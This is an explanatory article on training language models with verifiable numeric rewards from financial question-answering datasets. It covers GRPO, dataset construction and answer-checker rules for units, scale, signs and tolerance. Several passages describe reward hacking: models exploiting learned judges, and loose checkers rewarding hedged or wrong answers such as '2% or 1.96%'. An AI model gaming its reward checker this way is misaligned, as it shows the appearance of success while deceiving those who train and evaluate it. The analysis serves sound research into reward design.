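# Verifiable numeric-answer rewards from financial question-answering datasets and what they train

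## How a checked financial answer becomes a training signal

Verifiable numeric-answer rewards are scores used to train language models on questions whose correct answer is a stored number, called the answer key. The model writes an answer, and a program called the answer checker compares it with the key. The resulting score, usually 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, is the verifiable reward, and it guides a small change in the model. In finance, the questions come from professional exams and from datasets built on company reports, such as FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA.

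Suppose a table gives a company's revenue as 1,000 last year and 1,020 this year, and a question asks for the growth rate. The correct answer in the key is 2%. A language model receives the table and question as one piece of text, the prompt, and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce 2% on one attempt and 102% on the next. Training can shift these probabilities with or without a worked solution for the model to copy.

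### With a worked solution, and without one

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) needs a worked solution, such as "The change is 20. Divided by last year's 1,000, that is 0.02, or 2%." Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of this text, given the tokens before it. It does this by minimising −log π(o | x), where x is the prompt, o is the written solution and π(o | x) is the model's probability of producing o given x. *Fin-R1* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes this as cloning behaviour, with the limit that a model cannot learn from the examples what they lack.

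Writing tens of thousands of solutions by hand is expensive, so developers often have a stronger model write them. SFT on a stronger model's output is called distillation. Developers normally discard the solutions that reach a wrong answer, so the training data loses the questions the stronger model can't answer correctly, which are often the interesting ones. Liu and colleagues could still use such questions in their later, reward-based stage, because that stage requires only the answer key.

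Such a stage is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model produces its own answers, and training strengthens the ones that the checker accepts. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, defines the reward as a fixed amount if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and subtracts a penalty when the model drifts far from its starting version. Earlier practice used a reward model instead of a checker. A reward model is a second neural network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. For school mathematics, the checking function in *Tulu 3* simply takes the last number in the response and compares it with the answer key. The same function would work for the growth question.

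### Eight attempts at one question

A reward of 1 provides no new information if the model always answers 2%, but a lot if it almost never does. An older algorithm, PPO, accounts for this by training another network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate the model's expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which uses fewer computing resources. GRPO has the model answer the same question several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. The group had 64 answers in *DeepSeekMath* and 16 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which made the method famous.

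Here is an invented group of eight for the growth question, with a checker strict enough to reject 1.96%.

| Final answer | How the response got there | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20 ÷ 1,000 | 1 | +1.73 |
| 2% | 20 ÷ 1,020, rounded to a whole percent | 1 | +1.73 |
| 1.96% | 20 ÷ 1,020 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 102% | 1,020 ÷ 1,000 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 20 | subtracted and stopped | 0 | −0.58 |
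| 3% | misread 1,020 as 1,030, then 30 ÷ 1,000 | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0.2% | 20 ÷ 1,000, with a slip in the division | 0 | −0.58 |
| 0.02% | 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02, then added a percent sign | 0 | −0.58 |

The last column is the advantage, the quantity that GRPO actually trains on:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Two of the eight answers match the key, so the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. When k answers out of G are right, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which here is √12/8, or about 0.433. A matching answer therefore gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a failing one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero.

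Training then raises the probability of the tokens in the two rewarded responses and lowers it for the tokens in the other six, in proportion to each response's advantage. GRPO also limits how much one update can change the probabilities. Many developers add a point to the reward when a response puts its reasoning and answer in the required places. If all eight responses do this, the point raises every reward and the mean by the same amount, so the advantages don't change.

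If all eight responses give the correct answer of 2%, every reward is 1, the mean is 1, and every difference from the mean is 0. If all eight are wrong, the rewards and their mean are 0, so the differences are again 0. The spread of the rewards is also zero in both cases, so developers add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, and the advantages are zero. The group then doesn't change the model, except through the penalty for drift.

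Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for right-or-wrong rewards, a question's update equals the spread of rewards within its group of responses multiplied by the contrast between the right and wrong responses. The spread is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when it is unanimous. A model that succeeds with probability p produces a unanimous group of eight with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is about 10% at p = 0.25 and 66% at p = 0.95, so an easy growth question soon contributes little. On Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 mathematics problems with measured success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of unanimous groups at 44% for groups of eight. *DAPO* (2025) samples extra questions and discards those with unanimous groups until the batch is full. This keeps the batch useful but requires more sampling, and the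 model still learns nothing from a question it never solves.

GRPO can directly strengthen only answers that the model already sometimes produces. *DeepSeekMath* reports that after reinforcement learning the majority answer among several samples was right more often, but the chance that at least one sample was right did not improve. This suggests that the training made existing ability more reliable and added little to it. The results in *DeepSeek-R1* are harder to explain this way. A model with no SFT stage went from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and began to check and revise its own work during training. That seems like more than a gain in reliability, although accuracy on single attempts cannot distinguish a new ability from a rare one that has become common.

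### Four steps, one score

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *TAT-LLM*, break table questions like this one into extracting the relevant figures, writing the equation and executing it. For some datasets they also have the model predict the scale of the answer (thousand, million, percent and so on). Put together, that gives four steps:

- finding the figures: 1,000 and 1,020, each from the right column;
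- choosing the formula: the change divided by last year's revenue;
- calculating: 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.02;
- stating the result: 2%, with the right sign and unit.

The reward depends only on the last of these. The response that ended in 0.02% had the right figures, formula and quotient, but it gets the same −0.58 as the response that misread the table. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) notes the general problem that an almost correct solution counts for no more than a complete hallucination. GRPO with a reward on the final answer makes this slightly worse, because every token of a response carries the same advantage. Training therefore makes the correct steps in the 0.02% response less likely, along with the stray percent sign.

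The check can also make the opposite error and reward faulty reasoning. One of the two rewarded responses divided by this year's revenue, which is the wrong base, but its answer was still correct after rounding. *FINQA* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the dataset, warned that scoring by final answer overestimates performance because a model sometimes gets the right number by chance. When the same scoring is used in training, it also reinforces the faulty reasoning behind those answers.

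In the invented group, the advantages of the responses that divided by 1,020 sum to +1.15 (+1.73 − 0.58). The advantages of those that divided a change in revenue by 1,000 sum to zero apart from rounding (+1.73 − 3 × 0.58). Taken alone, this group therefore favours the wrong formula, dividing by 1,020.

That coincidence arises because the numbers are small, and other questions should mostly correct for it. An example from Zhu and colleagues asks for the percentage change in gaming revenue from 10,353 million to 11,386 million. Dividing the change by the earlier figure gives the correct answer, 9.98%. Dividing by the later figure gives 9.07%, which no reasonable rounding would make match the answer key. A reward on final answers therefore does select for valid working, but only statistically, and only if the dataset has enough questions on which invalid working leads to a different number.

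A model's score can also depend heavily on calculation alone. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models to write out their steps, then had an external program execute the equation. Using the program raised accuracy on FinQA from 48.47% to 65.13% for the model with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and from 70.10% to 76.81% for the model with 70 billion. On about one question in six, the smaller model had set up the problem correctly but got the calculation wrong. A reward on final answers could therefore raise such a model's score considerably by improving its arithmetic, without improving its choice of what to calculate.

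One could score each reasoning step instead. In *DeepSeekMath*'s test, this worked better than a single score at the end, but a learned model judged the steps. *DeepSeek-R1* rejected learned judges for reasoning tasks because models had found ways to exploit them in long training runs, and because retraining the judges takes computing power.

### Why developers like it anyway

A crude score has advantages when a machine can compute it. Once an answer key exists, a checker can mark millions of answers at almost no cost, and nobody has to rank them by hand. The score also leaves little room for dispute, because a response either contains 2% or does not. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, verifiable rewards remove both the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says the only failure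 left is an answer that passes the check without being correct. That understates the problem, given how easily the growth question produced such an answer. Still, in *Tulu 3*, adding a reward model's score to the checker's gave noisier results than using the checker's score alone.

In *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning*, Hayrapetyan, Kalmykov and colleagues (2026) selected questions whose answers a short rule could check, because they considered a precise reward on fewer tasks better than a noisy reward on more. GRPO on those questions, with no SFT beforehand, raised one small model's score from 56.0% to 59.0% and another's from 61.0% to 64.0% on a 778-question mix of exam, trading and FinQA questions. Ordinary SFT lowered the scores of two other models by 3.2 and 4.0 points. Because the models differ, these results don't show which method is better, but they do show that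 scores on financial questions can rise without any worked solutions in the training data.

### Skill or judgment

In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book, Verma (2026) writes that SFT teaches form, tuning on preferences teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment, with a program as the judge. Teaching judgment is a large claim in finance, where judgment means deciding which figures, comparisons, assumptions and conclusions fit a question, including when no answer is warranted. This resembles the professional judgement that auditing standards require, which a definition quoted by the UK's Financial Reporting Council (2022) describes in terms of "informed decisions about the courses of action that are appropriate in the circumstances". In the growth question, someone had made nearly all of those decisions before the model began to answer. The question named the measure, the table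 contained the two relevant figures, and the answer key implied that an answer existed.

The effects of this training may extend beyond such questions. Results from mathematics, where the method is older, are mixed. In *Tulu 3*, the version with 8 billion parameters improved on the tests that matched its rewards (from 84.3% to 87.6% on school mathematics), but its average over twelve benchmarks barely changed, from 64.4 to 64.8, and its scores for general knowledge and truthfulness fell slightly. In *DeepSeekMath*, reinforcement learning on questions from two English datasets also raised scores on Chinese mathematics tests that were not part of that training, in one case from 84.6% to 88.8%. The reward there came from a learned model whose own training relied on answer checks, and the transfer was modest because it stayed within mathematics. Finance requires broader transfer, from finding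 a percentage in a table to deciding what it means. These results leave open whether rewards for matching a stored number build financial judgment or only skill at finding figures and calculating with them.

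## What the dataset questions ask for

A reward can train a model only in what the question requires it to do. To answer the growth question, the model had to find two figures and apply one formula. Most questions in FinQA, ConvFinQA and TAT-QA require little more than that, partly because of how researchers selected the pages and instructed the question writers. Exam questions and some newer datasets also require the model to recall a specialist formula.

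### One page and one table

For FinQA, Chen and colleagues used reports that S&P 500 companies published between 1999 and 2019. They kept pages with at most one table, then dropped tables with more than 20 rows, more than two header rows or a nested structure. Eleven US-based finance professionals, including accountants and MBAs, wrote up to two questions per page, skipping pages where they couldn't think of a meaningful question. They also wrote each calculation as a short program of at most five operations. This produced 8,281 questions on 2,789 pages, with an average of 688 tokens of text and table.

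The filter was sensible for a first dataset, but it left out part of the real task. Tables in company reports often have nested headings and subtotals, and picking the right cell takes some understanding of the accounts.

Division makes up 45% of the operations in FinQA, subtraction 28%, addition 15% and multiplication 6%. About 59% of the programs have one step, 33% have two and 8% have three or more. The table alone is enough to answer 62% of the questions and the text alone is enough for 23%, although the instructions encouraged question writers to write questions that need both. A typical question therefore asks for a ratio, a difference or a percentage change between numbers in one table.

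One of the harder questions concerns Garmin, which makes navigation devices. It asks how the number of shares vested changed from 2005 to 2006, considering the weighted average fair value of options. (Shares vest when employees gain full rights to them.) The text gives the total fair value of the vested shares, 9,413 in 2006 and 8,249 in 2005. The table gives a fair value per option of $20.01 and $9.48. The annotated program divides each total by that year's value and subtracts:

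9,413 ÷ 20.01 − 8,249 ÷ 9.48 ≈ 470 − 870 = −400

An analyst might object to this method because the table's values are for options granted in each year, while most options that vest in a given year were normally granted earlier. But the question specifies the divisor, so a model can earn the reward without checking whether it is right.

FinQA's training and test questions come from different reports, and they may differ in other ways. *A Robustly Optimized Long Text to Math Models for Numerical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zhang and Yu, 2022) trained a classifier to recognise which part of the dataset a question came from. It reached an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The classifier may owe some of this score to recognising pages, since many pages have two questions. Still, the result suggests that improving on the test set takes more than memorising the training questions.

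### Conversations and copied answers

ConvFinQA turns FinQA's questions into conversations but adds few new calculations. In *ConvFinQA*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) split FinQA's programs into single operations, inserted turns that require looking up one number, and sometimes joined two questions about the same page. Finance professionals then worded the turns and skipped redundant ones, which produced 3,892 conversations with 14,115 questions.

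One ConvFinQA conversation starts with a company's share-based compensation cost in 2010 (18.1) and the related tax benefit (−6.3). It then asks for their sum (11.8), the same sum for 2009 (9.4), and the change between the two sums (2.4). The last question would take three steps on its own, but the earlier turns have already computed both sums, so only a subtraction is left. About 35% of the questions only require looking up a number, and another 35% take one operation. The difficulty is keeping track of what "that sum" refers to. The best model of 2022 scored 72% on conversations made from one FinQA question, but 52% on the second half of conversations made from two. Since ConvFinQA reuses FinQA's pages and programs, a gain on it after training on FinQA is weak evidence of transfer.

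Zhu, Lei and colleagues (2021) had about 30 finance students write the questions for *TAT-QA*. The researchers kept tables with 3 to 30 rows and 3 to 6 columns, required at least two relevant paragraphs around each table, and discarded about two thirds of the candidates. The 16,552 questions come from 182 reports. Half of the answers are words or figures copied from the page, 42% are the results of arithmetic, 6% are items picked out by comparison, and 2% are counts.

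An arithmetic question in TAT-QA asks what share of Microsoft's 2019 revenue came from its commercial cloud business. The text gives cloud revenue as $38.1 billion, while the table gives total revenue as 125,843 under the heading "in millions". The model has to combine the two sources and convert the units to get 30.28%.

### How much finance the questions need

Chen and colleagues had two other finance professionals answer 200 FinQA questions. The professionals' execution accuracy averaged 91.16%, compared with 50.68% for crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. ConvFinQA has a similar gap, with 89.44% for professionals and 46.90% for crowd workers.

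Both papers interpret these gaps as evidence that the questions require expertise, but the crowd workers may also have been less careful or less numerate. They agreed with each other only about 60% of the time on FinQA, and nobody tested careful, numerate people without financial training, which would have separated the two explanations. The pay suggests that the questions aren't very deep. FinQA's question writers earned about $2 per question and $35 per hour, so they took roughly three and a half minutes to read a page, write a question and program its answer. For TAT-QA, Zhu, Lei and colleagues encouraged questions that people without much financial knowledge could answer.

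The best evidence that the questions require financial knowledge is an error analysis in the FinQA paper. Chen and colleagues examined 50 failures of their best model, which had an execution accuracy of 61.24%. They attributed 15% of the failures to the model's search step missing the right sentences or table rows. They attributed about half of the rest, or roughly two in five of all failures, mainly to a lack of financial knowledge. They attributed the other half mainly to errors in numerical reasoning, such as unit conversions and matching numbers to years, although many cases involved both kinds of error.

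In one published example of the "financial knowledge" required, the model had to know that the drawn part of a credit line is the total minus the part still available. A glossary could supply that knowledge. Another question asks for the net change in a company's tax positions during 2014. The table shows an increase of 53,818 and a decrease of 36,528, for a net change of 17,290. The answer key adds 157 for interest and penalties, and Chen and colleagues attribute the model's failure partly to not knowing to include this amount. However, the 157 is a year-end balance, not a change during the year, so an accountant could reasonably reject the key.

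One question in the numerical half asks for the percentage change in the total value of a company's non-vested shares. The annotated program multiplies the number of shares by the value per share in each year before comparing the totals. The model's program leaves out the value per share and calculates (713 − 762) ÷ 762. Because the value per share was $42 in both years, it cancels out and both programs give −6.4%. Chen and colleagues list the model's program as an error, but it would have earned the full reward if only the final number were checked.

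Failures to extract the right evidence made up 84 of 100 sampled errors for TAT-QA but only 15% for FinQA, probably mostly because the two analyses categorize errors differently. The FinQA analysis counts picking the wrong year's number from the right row as a numerical reasoning error, while the TAT-QA analysis counts it as wrong evidence. In both datasets, a large share of the failures came from selecting and relating figures, which requires attention more than financial expertise.

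Calculation was another obstacle for early language models. In *GPT-3 Models are Few-Shot Financial Reasoners*, Salles de Padua, Qureshi and Karakaplan (2023) found that GPT-3 answered about 5% of FinQA questions correctly when given entire pages. Accuracy rose to 20% with only the relevant passages, and to 50% when GPT-3 wrote the formula and a calculator executed it. Each experiment used only 20 questions, but the differences are large.

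The questions often specify choices that would otherwise require judgment. In one FinQA question, the model must calculate what Kellogg's underlying operating profit would be in 2014 if it grew at the same pace as in 2013. The answer is 2,098 × (2,098 ÷ 2,014) ≈ 2,186. The model only has to apply the growth rate, whereas an analyst would also have to decide whether it was plausible.

### Exams, longer documents and harder formulas

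Exam questions require more knowledge and usually less reading. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) uses official mock exams for the CFA, a qualification for investment professionals. These have 180 multiple-choice questions at Level I, 88 at Level II and 44 at Level III, with three options each, so a model that guesses is right a third of the time. Some questions come with a case study, but the candidate has to remember the formulas. CFLUE and FinanceIQ collect multiple-choice questions from Chinese professional finance exams. *RealFin* (2026) combines English CFA questions with Chinese questions for the CPA, an accounting qualification, and found that general-purpose models did worst on complex calculations. Many other exam questions require only a definition or a rule and no calculation.

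Other datasets keep numeric answers but use longer documents. DocFinQA pairs FinQA questions with the full company filings they came from, which average more than 100,000 words. *DocMath-Eval* (Zhao, Long and colleagues, 2023) includes new questions about entire quarterly and annual reports. The median document for these questions has 25,149 words and 46 tables, compared with 504 words and one table in its sample of FinQA and TAT-QA questions. The median number of operations rises from two to four. Two CFA charterholders each answered 25 of the new questions and averaged 76%, compared with the 91% that experts had reached on questions about shorter documents.

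The questions are easier for a model to answer when it is given the right page. For *T²-RAGBench*, Strich, Isgorur and colleagues (2025) had experts check questions from FinQA, ConvFinQA and a later version of TAT-QA. Only 11.8% had a single correct answer without their page, because the rest left out details such as the company or year. Strich and colleagues then rewrote the questions to include such details. Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, answered 76% of the rewritten FinQA questions correctly when given the right page. When it had to find the page among FinQA's 2,789, its accuracy fell to 47% with the best search method.

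FinanceMath and FinanceReasoning have short problems with harder formulas. FinanceMath has 1,200 questions that need specialist knowledge. *FinanceReasoning* (Tang et al., 2025) combines revised questions from four earlier test sets, including FinanceMath, with 908 new ones. GPT-4o drafted the new questions from a library of financial formulas, and people with financial training corrected them.

In one example, a hedge fund starts with $120 million and earns 35%. It charges a management fee of 2% of the year-end value and an incentive fee of 20%, calculated after the management fee, with a hurdle rate of 5%. The question asks for the investors' net return in dollars. The fund ends the year with $162 million, and the management fee is $3.24 million. The remaining $158.76 million exceeds the hurdle of $126 million by $32.76 million, so the incentive fee is $6.55 million. The investors gain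 $32.21 million.

This problem requires more financial knowledge than calculating a percentage change. It also requires choosing a convention, because some funds charge the incentive fee on the whole profit once they pass the hurdle, which would reduce the investors' gain to $31.01 million. The answer key does not accept that figure, so training on it would teach a default convention rather than the habit of checking the fund's terms.

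Tang and colleagues measure difficulty from the solution program as

ln(max(o, 1)) + ln(max(l + p, 1))

where o is the number of operators, l the number of lines of code and p the number of pairs of parentheses. The formula measures the length of a calculation, which can differ from how hard it is to decide what to calculate. But the two seem to go together here. Among failures of the model DeepSeek-R1, wrong formulas contributed to 1 of 20 on easy questions, 6 of 20 on medium ones and 14 of 40 on hard ones. Giving GPT-4o relevant formulas from the library raised its score on the hard questions from 83.2% to 91.6%. These questions do test whether a model can choose a formula that fits the stated conditions, which is one part of financial judgment. They also supply all the necessary information, as Tang and colleagues point out, so a model never has to notice that something is missing.

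*FinMathBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made problems harder by chaining formulas together. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell from 88.4% with one formula to 42.1% with four. If errors at each step were independent, accuracy with four would be about 61% (0.884⁴), so chaining itself seems to add difficulty, although only 57 questions used four formulas. He and colleagues also found that models often "corrected" valid but extreme values to more typical ones. They rightly consider this dangerous in a market crisis, but questioning an implausible figure is also part of an analyst's job, and a numeric reward penalises a model for acting on such doubts whenever the answer key uses the figure as stated.

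None of these collections normally prints the formula next to the question, but they differ in how much the wording gives away.

| Questions | What the model reads | Formula | Length of the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | one page, about 690 tokens | usually clear from the wording | one step in 59% of questions, two in 33% |
| ConvFinQA | one page and the earlier turns | mostly laid out by the earlier turns | none in 35%, one step in 35%, two in 25% |
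| TAT-QA | one table and at least two paragraphs | usually clear from the wording | arithmetic in 42% |
| CFA, CPA, CFLUE, FinanceIQ | short question or case, with options | recalled from study | often none |
| DocFinQA | full filing, over 100,000 words | as in FinQA | as in FinQA |
| DocMath-Eval, new questions | full report, median 25,149 words | sometimes needs expertise | median of four operations |
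| FinanceMath | short problem, sometimes a table | needs specialist knowledge | mostly medium or hard on Tang and colleagues' scale |
| FinanceReasoning, hard questions | short problem, sometimes a table | chosen from the stated conditions | about ten operators on average |

### What current models still get wrong

*FINESSE-Bench* (2026) tested recent models on the three main datasets. The last row below gives the human results from the original papers, which used different samples and scoring rules, so the comparison is rough.

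| | FinQA | ConvFinQA | TAT-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.7% | 90.9% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.3% | 89.3% | 94.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 79.2% | 89.1% | 93.8% |
| Human experts | 91.2% | 89.4% | 84.1% |

These scores are from May 2026, and the strongest models of late 2026 probably do somewhat better. A model at this level has little left to learn from TAT-QA. If Claude Sonnet 4.6 were trained with groups of eight answers and succeeded 95.9% of the time on every question, all eight answers would be correct in 71% of the groups, and those groups would provide no training signal. The share would be even higher if some questions are harder than others, as they surely are.

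Some of the additional room for improvement that FinQA seems to offer is illusory. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored only 3.6 points higher than the much older Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Tang and colleagues had to correct or clarify 14% of the questions in a test set derived from FinQA. A strong model that trains on the questions it still gets wrong may partly learn to reproduce mistakes in the answer key.

Some models also score close to the maximum on the exams. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025), Gemini 3.0 Pro scored 97.6% on Level I mock exams and GPT-5 scored 94.3% on Level II. Scores on the exam-style sets in *FINESSE-Bench* are lower and vary more, from 81% to 92% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 65% to 86% for GPT-5.4.

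OpenAI's o1 scored 89.1% on FinanceReasoning's 238 hard questions in 2025 by writing programs. In AIMultiple's *Benchmark of 90+ LLMs in Finance*, Alibaba's much newer Qwen3.8-Max scored 88.2%, two questions fewer. Scores may have plateaued, though Alibaba's models are not the strongest available. Questions about long documents probably leave more room for improvement. The best model on DocMath-Eval's new questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored only 40.0%, but that result is from 2024 and is weak evidence about current models.

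Most financial training projects use small models, which fail often enough to produce mixed groups. The two that Hayrapetyan and colleagues improved with GRPO got about four questions in ten wrong beforehand. Many of small models' failures are in reading and arithmetic, which a numeric reward can improve. FinQA and TAT-QA are therefore still useful for training them, even if they mostly learn to do what larger models already can.

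Questions useful for training the strongest models will have to leave more of the work to the model. *BigFinanceBench* (2026) has 928 questions about financial research, and 30% of them need several sources. Snorkel AI's *finance reasoning* benchmark has tasks that take 12 steps of reasoning and tool use on average. Snorkel AI has also released a training environment, also named FinQA, with 290 questions about 22 companies. In *BigFinanceBench*, 70% of the answers have at most 20 characters, so a program could check many of them against a key, even when finding the answer takes much more work than reading one page.

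## Writing the answer checker for units, scale, sign, percentages and rounding

Exact matching is the simplest way to check an answer, but it rejects ordinary financial answers that are correct but written or rounded differently from the key. Liu and colleagues show a response of 13.12% where the key was 13.1%, and another of $46.18 billion where the key was 46184055450.1. Both responses are right, but exact matching rejects them. Developers therefore loosen the comparison, but every looser comparison also accepts some wrong answers. Which ones it accepts depends on small decisions, such as whether the program uses the percent sign to interpret the number before deleting it.

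A rule-based checker normally extracts the answer from the response, strips symbols and parses the rest as a number. It then determines the scale, percentage format and sign, and compares the result with the answer key within a tolerance. Each step can cause the checker to accept a wrong answer or reject a correct one.

### From a response to a number

A checker that takes the last number in the response as the answer is easy to write but crude. If a model answers the growth question with "Revenue grew 2% compared with 2018", the checker extracts 2018 and rejects a correct answer. If the model writes "Revenue grew 102%, against a target of 2%", the checker extracts 2% and accepts an incorrect one.

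Most financial projects avoid this by making the model put its answer in a marked place. Liu and colleagues check only the text between two answer tags. *MERIT* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a system that answers questions about images of tables, does the same. The checker still has to reject a field that contains two candidate answers. Otherwise a model could write "2% or 1.96%" and get the reward if either one matches.

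Stripping symbols from an answer can destroy information. Accountants often write negative numbers in parentheses, so "(6.3)" means −6.3. A program that deletes the parentheses rejects this answer when the key is −6.3 and accepts it when the key is 6.3. Deleting currency symbols makes €38.1 billion match $38.1 billion. The percent sign is the most dangerous to delete early. If the key stores the growth rate as 0.02, the right answer "2%" becomes 2 and fails, while the wrong answer "0.02%" becomes 0.02 and passes.

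The parser then converts the remaining text to a number. A parser that stops at the first character it can't read turns "1/50" into 1, so the checker rejects a correct answer of 2%. It also turns "2–3%" into 2, so the checker accepts a range where the answer should be a single number. Evaluating the text as arithmetic fixes the fraction but causes other errors. Tang and colleagues found a question about "the range of" some values that models could interpret as asking for either the two ends, 70.18-81.05, or the distance between them, 10.87. A parser that reads the hyphen as a minus sign gets −10.87 from the two ends, and a checker that ignores signs counts that as a match for 10.87.

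### Scale, percentages and signs

Company tables usually give amounts in thousands or millions and say so only in a heading. Suppose the answer key is 125,843, copied from a table in millions. A checker that ignores scale words rejects the correct answer, $125.843 billion, and accepts $125,843, which is too small by a factor of a million.

TAT-QA's official metric scores a number and its scale together. According to *Gold-Guided Programmatic Distillation for Financial Reasoning over Hybrid Tables and Text* (Dong, Zhao and Chen, 2026), the model outputs a number and a scale label, which can be thousand, million, percent or empty. The evaluator applies the label to the number, writes the result as a string and compares it with the key. If the key is 125,843 million, an answer of 125,843 labelled "thousand" earns nothing. A question about the share of Microsoft's revenue that came from its commercial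 cloud requires both 30.28 and "percent". By this description, 1,500 thousand and 1.5 million should count as the same answer, but 30.3 percent should fail against a key of 30.28 percent because the metric doesn't allow for coarser rounding.

This strictness greatly affects scores. Dong and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model on 831 TAT-QA questions that involve a derivation. Before any tuning, it got 46.3% right, and 122 of its 445 errors were in the scale alone. A checker that ignored scale would have scored it at about 61%. After fine-tuning on programs that printed both the number and the scale, the best version made only 22 such errors. Models evidently learn to state the scale quite easily when the training data requires it, so there is little reason for a checker to ignore it.

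Percentages need a separate rule because an answer of 0.98 can also be written as 98%, which is equal by definition, or as a bare 98. Liu and colleagues prompt the judge that checks answers to accept 98% for 0.98. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use nearly the same wording in *DianJin-R1* to evaluate FinQA answers, with 88% and 0.88 as the example. Jiang and colleagues get the same result by converting percentages to fractions before comparing.

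Many of Tang and colleagues' questions ask for a percentage but have an answer key with no percent sign, such as 8.71. If the checker converts a response of "8.71%" to 0.0871 and leaves the key unchanged, it rejects a correct answer. Accepting any response that matches the key after multiplying or dividing by 100 would fix this, but it would also accept 0.02% when the answer is 2%.

Signs are ambiguous in a similar way. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a company's cost of revenue falls from 51,896 to 48,881, a change of −5.81%. If a question asks by what percentage the cost fell, the answer key is probably 5.81, and a strict checker rejects "−5.81%" from a model that calculated the change correctly. If the question asks for the percentage change, a checker that compares absolute values accepts "5.81%", which would mean the cost rose. Tang and colleagues report that the evaluation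 rules for FinanceMath ignored units and signs.

### How close is close enough

Jiang and colleagues convert percentages and then require an exact match. This rejects the 13.12% that Liu and colleagues wanted to accept, and generally penalises a model for giving more decimals than the answer key. An exact comparison therefore works only if the question specifies how far to round.

A more common rule accepts a response that rounds to the key. *Improved LLM Agents for Financial Document Question Answering* (Tan, Seng and colleagues, 2025) accepts 0.979 for 0.98. The Fin-R1 prompt accepts 1.98 for 2, and the DianJin-R1 prompt accepts 7.96 for 8. The percentage margin depends on the key's value and how many digits it has. Anything from 0.975 to 0.985 rounds to 0.98, a margin of about 0.5% on either side. For a key of 8 the margin is about 6%, and for a key of 2 it is 25%, because 1.5 and 2.49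 both round to 2.

A fixed relative margin avoids this. BizBench, a collection of business and finance questions, allowed 1%. Tang and colleagues considered that too loose and cut it to 0.2%, and three of their questions show how hard it is to choose a figure:

- A two-year bond has a key of 854.466. The model DeepSeek-R1 wrongly added a risk premium to the first year's interest rate and got 851.299, which is 0.37% too low.
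- A put option has a key of $5.46. DeepSeek-R1 used the right formula but rounded too much along the way and got $5.44, which is also 0.37% too low.
- A fund's three-year return has a key of 0.548%. A model that correctly rounded this to 0.55% would be 0.36% too high.

The three answers differ from the reference answer by nearly the same amount, although one comes from a conceptual mistake, one from a careless calculation and one from no mistake at all. A 1% tolerance accepts all three, and 0.2% rejects them all. No tolerance can separate them, because the check uses only the distance between two numbers.

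Tang and colleagues had a better idea, which was to state the required unit, percentage format, sign and number of decimals in the questions, so that a model would know that 0.55% was not precise enough. Scores then rose even under stricter rules. On a test set derived from FinQA, DeepSeek-R1 went from 60.9% with the old questions and loose rules to 87.4% with the revised questions and strict ones. Tang and colleagues had corrected or clarified only 14% of those questions, so at least 12 points of the rise must have another cause, most likely the format instructions. Many of the earlier errors may therefore have come from guessing the wrong format rather than from weakness in finance.

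Strich and colleagues went the other way with a rule called Number Match. It takes the absolute values of the response and the key, a* and a, and computes

q = (a* ÷ a) × 10^(−round(log₁₀(a* ÷ a)))

The power of ten cancels any difference in scale. The rule accepts the response if q is within 1% of 1, or if a* and a are both below 0.01. It therefore ignores differences in sign and factors of ten. If answer keys are stored as fractions, it also treats any two growth rates below 1% as equal, even if one is three times the other.

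Strich and colleagues built Number Match to compare methods of searching for the right page. Its leniency about units is reasonable there because it applies to every method alike, but it would make the rule a very poor reward. Two of the eight invented responses to the growth question gave the correct 2%. Number Match would also accept 0.2%, 0.02% and the response that subtracted and stopped at 20, so five of the eight would earn the reward.

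The table applies four of these rules as written to the same answers.

| Key | Response | Liu and colleagues' prompt | Jiang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues, 0.2% | Strich and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.1% | 13.12%, right | accept | reject | accept | accept |
| 2% | 1.96%, wrong base | accept | reject | reject | reject |
| 2% | 0.02%, wrong by a factor of 100 | reject | reject | reject | accept |
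| −5.81% | 5.81%, wrong direction | reject | reject | reject | accept |
| 854.466 | 851.299, wrong discount rate | reject | reject | reject | accept |

### When a tolerance rewards the wrong formula

The second row is worth working out in general, because growth rates are so common in these datasets. Let revenue go from O to N. The correct growth rate is g = (N − O) ÷ O. A model that divides by the new value gets

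h = (N − O) ÷ N = g ÷ (1 + g)

The relative error of this answer is

(g − h) ÷ g = 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + g) = g ÷ (1 + g)

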